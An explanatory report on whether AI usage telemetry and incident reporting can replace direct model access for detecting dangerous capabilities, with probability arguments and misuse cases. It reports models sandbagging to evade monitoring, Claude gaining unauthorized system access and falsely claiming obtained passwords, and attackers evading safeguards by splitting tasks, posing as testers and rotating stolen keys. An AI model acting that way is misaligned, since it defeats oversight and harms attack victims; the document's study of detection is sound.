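# Can Deployment Reporting Replace Model Access in Detecting Dangerous AI Capabilities?

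## Reporting channels and kinds of model access

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts in training until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Nobody can determine everything a model will be able to do from its weights alone, so a government worried about dangerous models has to gather evidence. It can collect information from a model's use (deployment-level reporting). It can also obtain model access, the ability to examine a model directly by querying it or inspecting its internals, often together with the developer's records.

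A regulator may well receive reports without having access to the model. California's Office of Emergency Services, for instance, runs a confidential portal for reports of critical safety incidents and for developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. By contrast, an outside tester with a few days' access before release can query the model but can't yet observe how customers use it.

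Model access takes up developers' staff time and exposes their secrets, so a regulator that could learn the same things from reports would have good reason not to seek it. But if reports reveal less than access would, a regulator relying on them might mistake a lack of reported dangers for evidence that a model has no dangerous capabilities.

### Who holds information about use

Usage telemetry is the record of how people use a hosted model (one that runs on a company's servers). It ranges from raw conversation logs to aggregate statistics. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon record. These providers count the tokens, or word fragments, that a model reads and writes for each request, and they count reasoning tokens separately. They also tie requests to an account and, less consistently, to a region. A company can tell from these figures who used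 a model and how heavily, but it needs the content of the prompts and answers to learn what the model was used for.

Companies keep that content for a limited time, if at all. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. Anthropic does not keep conversation content from its API by default, but it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, according to its *API and data retention*. It does so because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, according to *Covered Models*. When a customer uses these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stay in the cloud provider's environment, so the developer may not hold them.

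An incident report is an account, voluntary or required by law, of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), regulations and standards mostly leave monitoring to the companies that develop, provide or deploy a system. These companies use whatever operational data they have, while public incident databases rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, quotes a workshop participant who complained about this dependence on the press. Neither company monitoring nor public databases capture events that nobody noticed or connected with AI.

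An application registry lists AI systems or tools in use, with their purpose and provider, as reported by whoever operates or offers them. A regulator could learn from a registry that a hospital uses a certain model to sort patients, but not how the model behaves there. Stein and Dunlop (2024) argued in *Safe beyond sale* that in most cases governments do not even know whether their courts and utility companies use AI.

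Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing the use. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company still receives usage data, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) pointed out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. If people run the model on their own hardware, the data are spread across many small holders, and a government would struggle to collect them. This kind of use may be growing. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that more companies were looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. If a model is internal-only, meaning that its developer uses it but does not offer it to customers, only the developer has any logs of its use, and there are no customers to complain.

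### From raw log to regulator's file

Suppose someone spends six weeks using a hosted model to help break into a company's network, and spreads the work over four accounts. The evidence is fullest at the start, when the host has a transcript of each session (the full record of one model run, including the model's actions and, if the host keeps it, its written reasoning). But the transcripts do not show whether the break-in succeeded or what the intruder asked other companies' models to do. If the host keeps transcripts for only 30 days, the earliest ones will be deleted before the last sessions take place, unless they were flagged.

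The company then condenses what it has recorded. Automated classifiers, which sort text into harmless and suspect, pick out some sessions, and staff may or may not link the four accounts. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the content for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. An investigator in year five could find that a chat had been flagged but could not read it.

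Business customers have pressed for arrangements that let the developer see less from the outset. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the logs are kept in the customer's own cloud storage and the flags go to the customer's staff. Both designs should catch more than a policy of keeping nothing and checking each request separately. But if the culprit works for the customer, the culprit's employer holds the decisive evidence.

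Regulators receive even less information. A critical safety incident report in California must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company could describe the incident in more detail, but it may not be free to attach activity logs. Rao and colleagues note that these logs can contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Legislators may see less than regulators because companies' trade secrets may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

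Stein and colleagues proposed a way to recover some of what these steps lose. They sort the information into three kinds by who usually has it. Hosts know which applications build on a model and how heavily they use it. Application developers know what people do inside their products. Incidents and wider effects on society are mostly discovered through outside observation. Governments would request data points of each kind, such as the volume of use by industry, the intended purpose of requests, the degree to which applications let a model use tools, and the numbers of declined requests and closed accounts, and then link them. An incident alone shows that something went wrong, but linking it to usage data from the system involved, such as the reasoning logs of OpenAI's o1 model in the paper's example, can help a government work out which safeguard to change. The proposal also ties findings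 to follow-up action, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it after doctors report problems.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has adopted the three categories to describe what monitoring draws on in practice. Linking the data is difficult because each holder would have to pass on records that the others can match, and chat logs, which are among the most informative records, are also the most private. Stein and colleagues note that requiring a company to report misuse statistics gives it a reason to detect less misuse. Their examples mostly concern effects on society, such as biased hiring or heavy reliance on a few systems, and they offer the scheme as a complement to tests before release, without claiming that it could replace them.

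### Kinds of model access

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing only its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access may also let the tester read the model's visible reasoning, or use a version from which the developer has removed the safeguards (the refusals, classifiers and account checks that limit what users can get). It may allow limited fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

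Company information, which includes training data, training records, internal test results and what the staff know, is separate from access to the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to this information "outside-the-box" access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead count training data as part of white-box access. Keeping company information separate from white-box access is more useful, since a developer can hand over its training records and withhold the weights, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues also list board minutes, records of computing use, staff interviews, system logs and user complaints among the things an auditor might see. The line between reporting and access is therefore not perfectly sharp, because an auditor inside the company could read the same logs that an outside regulator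 receives only in summary.

Much of the value of deeper access comes from better elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. A black-box tester who gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or safeguards are blocking it. The model may also be sandbagging, or performing below its ability in a test. Grey-box access helps with both problems and can reduce the number of test runs needed. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million tries, a tester who sees only outputs needs about a million runs to expect to see it once. A tester who can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, can compute the chance of that exact answer directly.

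In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing how much access a test involved and proposed three levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions saved during training; a version without refusal training; visible reasoning; safety classifiers on or off | Topics left out of the training data and risky topics left in; intended behaviour; areas of fine-tuning; standing instructions and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
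| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds settings used in deployment, non-public connections to tools and data, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients (how the output would shift if the model's internal values changed), fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, and full access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data and how staff selected it, the software around the model, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules on employee access | More than 20 business days |

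Charnock and colleagues label AL1 "black-box", although it includes visible reasoning and a version without refusals, which make it grey-box by the definitions above. Their description of AL2 as providing "substantial" information is generous, since its entries for training data and safeguards are the same as AL1's. This is partly because no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data. AL2 differs from AL1 mostly in what the tester can do with the model.

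External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while even AL1, the lowest access level, sets a minimum of 20 business days. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They say that model access, information and time do not appear to be substitutes for one another, but that richer information or log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test. Both claims can be true, because log-probabilities save testing time, but a complete account of the training data does not let a tester see activations.

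### Capability, propensity and harm

The evidence a regulator needs depends on what it is trying to detect. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen has such a capability even if its safeguards block every attempt to get this help.

A propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. OpenAI's example is a system that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Many models could do that, and the concern is how often a given model does.

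Actual harm means harm that has already happened to somebody. Anthropic says that on July 30, 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Such incidents prove that the capability existed, at least in those conditions, but they don't show how often the models would do it again or how much more they could have done.

### The hazards, and what counts as a substitute

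The hazards to compare fall into rough groups according to where the danger arises. In one group, a person misuses a model to find software weaknesses or carry out a cyberattack, to get help with biological weapons, or to produce persuasive or deceptive material in quantity for influence operations and fraud. Distillation, which is copying a model by training on its outputs, also belongs in this group, although each request may look like ordinary use and the damage is that a rival, or someone less careful, obtains a model with similar abilities.

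Two more hazards, hidden objectives and backdoors, are properties of the model itself. A model with a hidden objective pursues a goal that its developer did not intend and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a hidden trigger is present, such as a phrase that someone planted in the training data. The last hazard, AI speeding up AI research, arises largely inside the developer, where models may help to build their successors before any customer has seen them.

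For each of these, deployment-level reporting can replace access only if it passes three tests. First, it must detect the hazard, which requires reports to differ depending on whether the hazard is present. If a dangerous model and a harmless one would generate the same reports, collecting more of them does not help.

Detection also has to come before serious harm. The relevant delay is the time from the first sign until the regulator can act, including the time it takes for someone to notice the sign and for the company to review it. The amount of warning needed varies by hazard. A wave of fraud may begin with small cases that a regulator can learn from, whereas the first successful biological attack could itself be the catastrophe.

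Finally, the evidence has to be strong enough to act on. An alert labeled "cyber, high severity" could come from a criminal or a legitimate security researcher. It might justify a call to the developer but fall well short of justifying an order to withdraw the model. The same three tests apply to model access, because an auditor who has one week and black-box access to a model that sandbags can also miss the hazard.

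## Theory: what can be inferred from use and from the absence of reports

A year without reports of AI-assisted attacks could mean that models are unable to assist with attacks, that nobody tried to use them this way, or that somebody succeeded and the regulator never heard about it. The regulator cannot determine which of these happened from probability theory alone, but can use it to work out how much the absence of reports should change its opinion.

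### The reporting chain

Six things have to happen before an incident report can reveal a dangerous capability. Someone has to attempt something harmful with the model, and the attempt has to work. Someone has to notice the harm and recognize that AI played a part in it. The event has to fall under the reporting rules, and somebody has to report it. The chance that one would-be attacker leads to a report is the product of the probabilities of these six steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

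Most successful attacks can go unreported even if each step towards a report is more likely than not to happen. Suppose people notice 80% of successful attacks, investigators recognize AI's role in 60% of those, the rules cover 80% of the cases they recognize, and companies report 80% of the cases covered. The chance that a successful attack leads to a report is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.3. These figures are only illustrative, but the last two steps do look unreliable in practice. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw, and the term "AI incident" has no clear definition.

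Epidemiologists have studied real chains of this kind. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, and only between 0.1% and 2% cause sudden paralysis. A doctor then has to notify the authorities and collect stool samples in time, and a laboratory has to find the virus. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, multiplied these probabilities for Australian children. The system had an 8.2% chance of detecting polio in a given month if there were about 199 infections in the country, and a 0.9% chance if there were about 20. The laboratory test detected about 97% of the infections that reached it, but very few infections got that far. In New South Wales, doctors collected adequate samples from only about a fifth of the notified cases.

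Health authorities can also check whether their reporting system is working. Illnesses other than polio paralyse at least one child in 100,000 each year, so a state that receives fewer notifications than this knows that it is missing cases. AI regulators have no such background rate, so they cannot easily tell a year without incidents from one in which nobody looked for them.

### A clean year

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. If it does, ten actors will try to use it during the year. Each will succeed with probability 0.2, and each success will lead to a report with probability 0.3. Each actor therefore has a 0.06 chance of producing a report, and the chance that none of the ten does so is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 0.54. If the model lacks the capability, there will be no reports at all, leaving aside false ones. By Bayes's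 rule, the probability that the capability exists after a clean year is

(0.5 × 0.54) / (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.35.

The regulator's estimate has fallen only from 50% to 35%. Veterinary scientists use the same formula to decide whether a region is free of an infection. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* applies it to Danish dairy herds.

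If the capability exists in this example, there is an 89% chance that at least one actor succeeds during the year, and a 43% chance that someone succeeds and the regulator receives no report. Any report that arrives comes after an attack has worked. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects waiting for a biological event before deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

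The result depends heavily on the number of attempts and the quality of reporting:

| Attempts in the year | Chance that a success leads to a report | Chance of a clean year if the capability exists | Estimate after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 14% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 5% | 4% |

A clean record is therefore quite good evidence about misuse that many people attempt, such as fraud, provided that some of the successes would be discovered. It is poor evidence about misuse that only a handful of people would ever try. The regulator usually does not know how many people tried, so it may not know which row of the table applies.

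The table also assumes that each success independently has a 0.3 chance of producing a report. The 0.3 could instead reflect doubt about the whole reporting system, with a 30% chance that it catches every success and a 70% chance that it catches none, perhaps because investigators cannot recognize AI involvement. In that case, the chance of a year with ten attempts and no reports rises to 73%, and the regulator's estimate falls only to 42%.

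The regulator also cannot simply add up the years without reports. Watkins and colleagues started from a 50% chance that Australia was free of polio and calculated how much five years without a detected case would raise it. The probability rose to 96.9% if they assumed the higher of two infection levels, but only to 56.5% if they assumed the lower. They gave older months less weight because travellers could have brought the virus back in since then. With equal weights, the probability at the lower level would have reached about 63%. A similar discount should apply to AI, and it should probably be steeper, because developers replace their models every few months and new users keep arriving.

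### Direct trials

A tester with access to the model can check for a dangerous capability without waiting for anyone to attempt misuse. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task 60% of the time and the tester runs the task 50 times. The expected number of successes is 30, and the chance of seeing none is 0.4^50, or about one in 10^20. If all 50 trials fail, the tester can practically rule out a 60% success rate.

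This calculation is correct only if the trials are independent, and they may share a cause of failure. If the tester uses the same poor prompt every time, or leaves out a tool that the model needs, all 50 trials can fail even though the model has the ability. They can also all fail if the model is sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A backdoor would also go undetected in any number of trials that did not include its trigger.

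Suppose the tester thinks there is a 10% chance that something of this kind would make every trial fail. Starting again from 50%, the estimate is about 9% after 50 failures and still about 9% after 5,000. If the tester puts the chance of a shared failure at 54%, the 50 trials provide the same amount of evidence as the clean year with ten actors.

A tester can fine-tune the model on the task, remove its refusals or give it better tools. Each change makes it less likely that one hidden cause explains all the failures, which repeating the same kind of trial does not do. A regulator that relies on reports cannot make these changes, because it does not control who attacks or how hard they try.

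### What a run of clean tests can rule out

Even when trials are independent, observing no events does not rule out rare ones. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the rate after n trials with no events is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Fifty trials with no events are consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. A million conversations with no events are consistent with a rate of up to about three per million, or 3,000 events in a billion conversations.

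The rule assumes that the tester would recognize every event. If the tester's checks catch only 30% of events, the bound rises to about 10/n. It also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations that concern the tester, and that n is known. A regulator that has received no incident reports cannot apply the rule, because it does not know how many attempts could have led to a report.

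*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of how tests can miss failures that occur in use. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts from real users would contain about 100.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to fill this gap by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses on the first try may yield dangerous instructions on the thousandth. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the prompt, or compute it from the model's log-probabilities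 for a particular harmful answer. A test in which the model never misbehaves can therefore show that some prompts come closer than others to producing the behaviour.

The highest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts, often in a regular way. If p is an elicitation probability, the score −log(−log p) rises with p. For the most dangerous prompts, this score tends to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts in the deployment.

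Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a one in 10^9 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10^6 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 4 at 10,000 and about 2.7 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, although the tester never saw it in the first 1,000 prompts.

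Weak prompts can also elicit the behaviour if there are enough of them. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

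Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, such a forecast can warn a developer about a failthat did not appear in the test. More troubling, the forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast at more than 1,000 times the size of its test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

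Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that real prompts are more varied than machine-written ones. If a rare kind of prompt appears in use but not in the test, the line describes only the common kinds, and no forecast based only on those can do much better.

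Other methods estimate the rate of rare failures without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and corrects the result to estimate the original model's rate. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the tester needs white-box access. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only black-box access and as few as 200 queries. However, they draw their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. All these methods require someone to query the model, so a regulator could not apply them to incident reports alone.

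### What real use covers

In real use, hundreds of millions of people will put a model into situations that no tester would think of, with files, tools and long conversations that are hard to invent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how useful this variety is. They took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had another model write a new one. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

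For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The simulation would also have caught a behaviour that nobody had designed a test for, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classed only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

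The method did less well at estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so a careful attacker could easily have stayed out of it.

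Breadth of use helps most with propensities, which can show up during ordinary tasks, and less with a dangerous capability that only a skilled and determined person would draw out. It also mainly helps the developer, because the simulation needs both private conversations and an unreleased model. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, which raised the average error only modestly in OpenAI's comparison, from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They would still need to query the model before release.

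### Finding rare misuse in a billion conversations

When someone misuses a hosted model, the evidence may be in the host's logs, but the host has to find it. If 100 out of one billion conversations are dangerous, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 90 true flags and about a million false ones. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation at random then has about a one in 11,000 chance of finding something dangerous.

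Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer security in 2000, for intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still did not appreciate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. For half the flags in the example to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 11 million.

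Real classifiers have improved but are still nowhere near that figure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. At that rate, a billion conversations would still yield 500,000 flags. This may be acceptable for blocking answers, where a false flag means one refused request for a user, but it is far too many for investigators to read.

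One remedy is to screen in stages, as Anthropic's system does. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and a better one checks only what the first has flagged. If a second classifier with the same error rates made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because both classifiers are likely to flag a virology student's homework.

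Another approach is to look only where misuse is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about fraud, calculates that if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack and the false-positive rate were 0.1%, 47.4% of interventions would be correct. It suggests concentrating checks on high-value moments such as large money transfers. An AI company could similarly apply its closest scrutiny to conversations about modifying pathogens, but it would miss misuse elsewhere.

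Reviewing accounts instead of single conversations can help even more. Suppose the billion conversations come from 50 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and all 100 dangerous ones come from five accounts. If the company investigates only accounts with at least four flags, it will almost certainly catch all five. If false flags fall at random, then on average fewer than one innocent account will reach that threshold.

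But false flags are not spread randomly across accounts. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone whose legitimate work triggers the classifier 30% of the time. About 4,500 innocent accounts would then reach four flags. The five dangerous accounts would still be about twelve times easier to find among them than a dangerous conversation was among the original flags. A company could feasibly review 4,500 accounts.

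This approach suits misuse that takes a long time. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would require weeks or months of interaction with AI systems, so it looks for prolonged patterns as well as individual questions. Further review narrows the flags again, and OpenAI investigates only a limited subset of cases in depth, according to *Our commitment to community safety*.

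An attacker can defeat account-level review by dividing the work among several accounts or several companies' models. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. Short retention periods also limit how far back a review can go.

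## Misuse reports drawn from AI companies' usage logs

Companies that run hosted models catch some misuse in their logs. Anthropic published accounts of what it had caught in March, August and November 2025, and a much more detailed one in September 2026. These accounts are a good way to judge usage telemetry because they show what a company found when it had the full conversations and a team of investigators.

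### How a company finds misuse

An investigation often begins with an automated classifier that reads the text of prompts and answers. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, which led investigators to a network of accounts.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its text. Researchers train it to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended its probes to cover the behaviour of its riskiest users. A probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations, but only whoever runs the model has them. Some usage telemetry therefore depends on white-box access. A regulator could receive a probe's alert, but without access to the model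 it could not reproduce the alert or check how often the probe is wrong.

Investigators also look for connections between accounts. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single account through their shared infrastructure. In another, an account logged in through the same proxies as a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and open sources among the outside sources of some leads. Anthropic first identified a Russian operation through a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation used Claude to write material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Its user had openly told Claude to insert pro-Russian talking points, and the station was broadcasting the results daily, but Anthropic did not identify the network until it received the tip. Once staff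 have a lead, they read the conversations, try to work out who is responsible, ban the accounts and, where they think it useful, inform governments and other companies.

An attacker can get past the early checks by making each request look harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored built software to split attacks into small technical tasks and pass them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic eventually detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. By then, the group had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning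 accounts, and it told the public in November.

The logs showed the group's targets and methods, but they did not prevent the first break-ins. They were also an unreliable record of what the attackers achieved, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but a regulator cannot infer from that figure how many of the break-ins would have failed without AI.

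### Summaries of many conversations

Classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of, and nobody can read millions of messages a day to find the rest. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to help find them. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model writes a title and description for each group, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. Clio also drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

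Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together. The researchers also used Clio to find that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

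For these safety searches, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace a result back to an account. A regulator that received only the ordinary summaries would have a weaker tool than the company does. Even the company's version of Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

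Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups designed their own studies with it. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the samples contained nothing from business or API customers, although attackers often work through the API. Anthropic also altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study because they described how users had got around its safeguards. This would hardly affect a study of how people work, but a regulator would probably want to see those groups of conversations first. According to the appendix, the summaries also tend to overstate harm, partly because the summarizing model's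 instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour.

*Urania* (2025) introduced a Google method with a stronger privacy guarantee, called differential privacy, under which the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. In the simplest form of the definition, including or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the analysts choose ε. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images. They kept ε at or below 0.04, so the factor is at most about 1.04.

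The same guarantee limits what a regulator could learn from the published results. Any test for whether a particular dangerous conversation took place, if it gives a false alarm 5% of the time, would detect a real conversation at most 5.2% of the time. Patterns that involve thousands of users would still be visible.

Clio has no such mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* how it could leak private information. They ran a local copy of the system and planted conversations that it would group with a target's conversation. The planted text also got the summarizing model to repeat what the target had said. They could extract an invented patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases when they knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

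Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic. Privacy testers at Imperial College London also failed to identify anyone from the pilot's summaries. Annamalai and colleagues are not persuaded, because an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, might know a study's design in advance. A regulator that asks for summaries therefore has to accept either some risk of leaks or a method that hides every individual user, including a lone dangerous one.

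### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. The report often gives the length of an operation, but rarely how long Anthropic took to notice it.

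One of the cyber cases involved a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors. For a month, the activist used API keys (credentials that let software use a model) collected from exposed software belonging to Anthropic's customers. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic does not say how the campaign was discovered.

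Such attacks can succeed in far less than a month. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An AI company that takes days to notice an operation like this may protect later victims but not the first ones.

The grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 concerned chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The applicants planned to find and engineer mutations that could help the virus spread and evade the immune system, working at a military research institute. In this case, the request itself revealed the risk. Investigators then found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a service that kept no data to hide their conversations, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that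 Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and Claude went on to help edit the project's research papers and other outputs.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that even after the investigation the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Similar experiments could also help to develop a vaccine. A regulator might investigate the institute because of the case, but would learn little about how much Claude could contribute to a weapon.

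Detection worked less well in other biological cases. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Another user reached Claude Opus 5 through a reseller and had it draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

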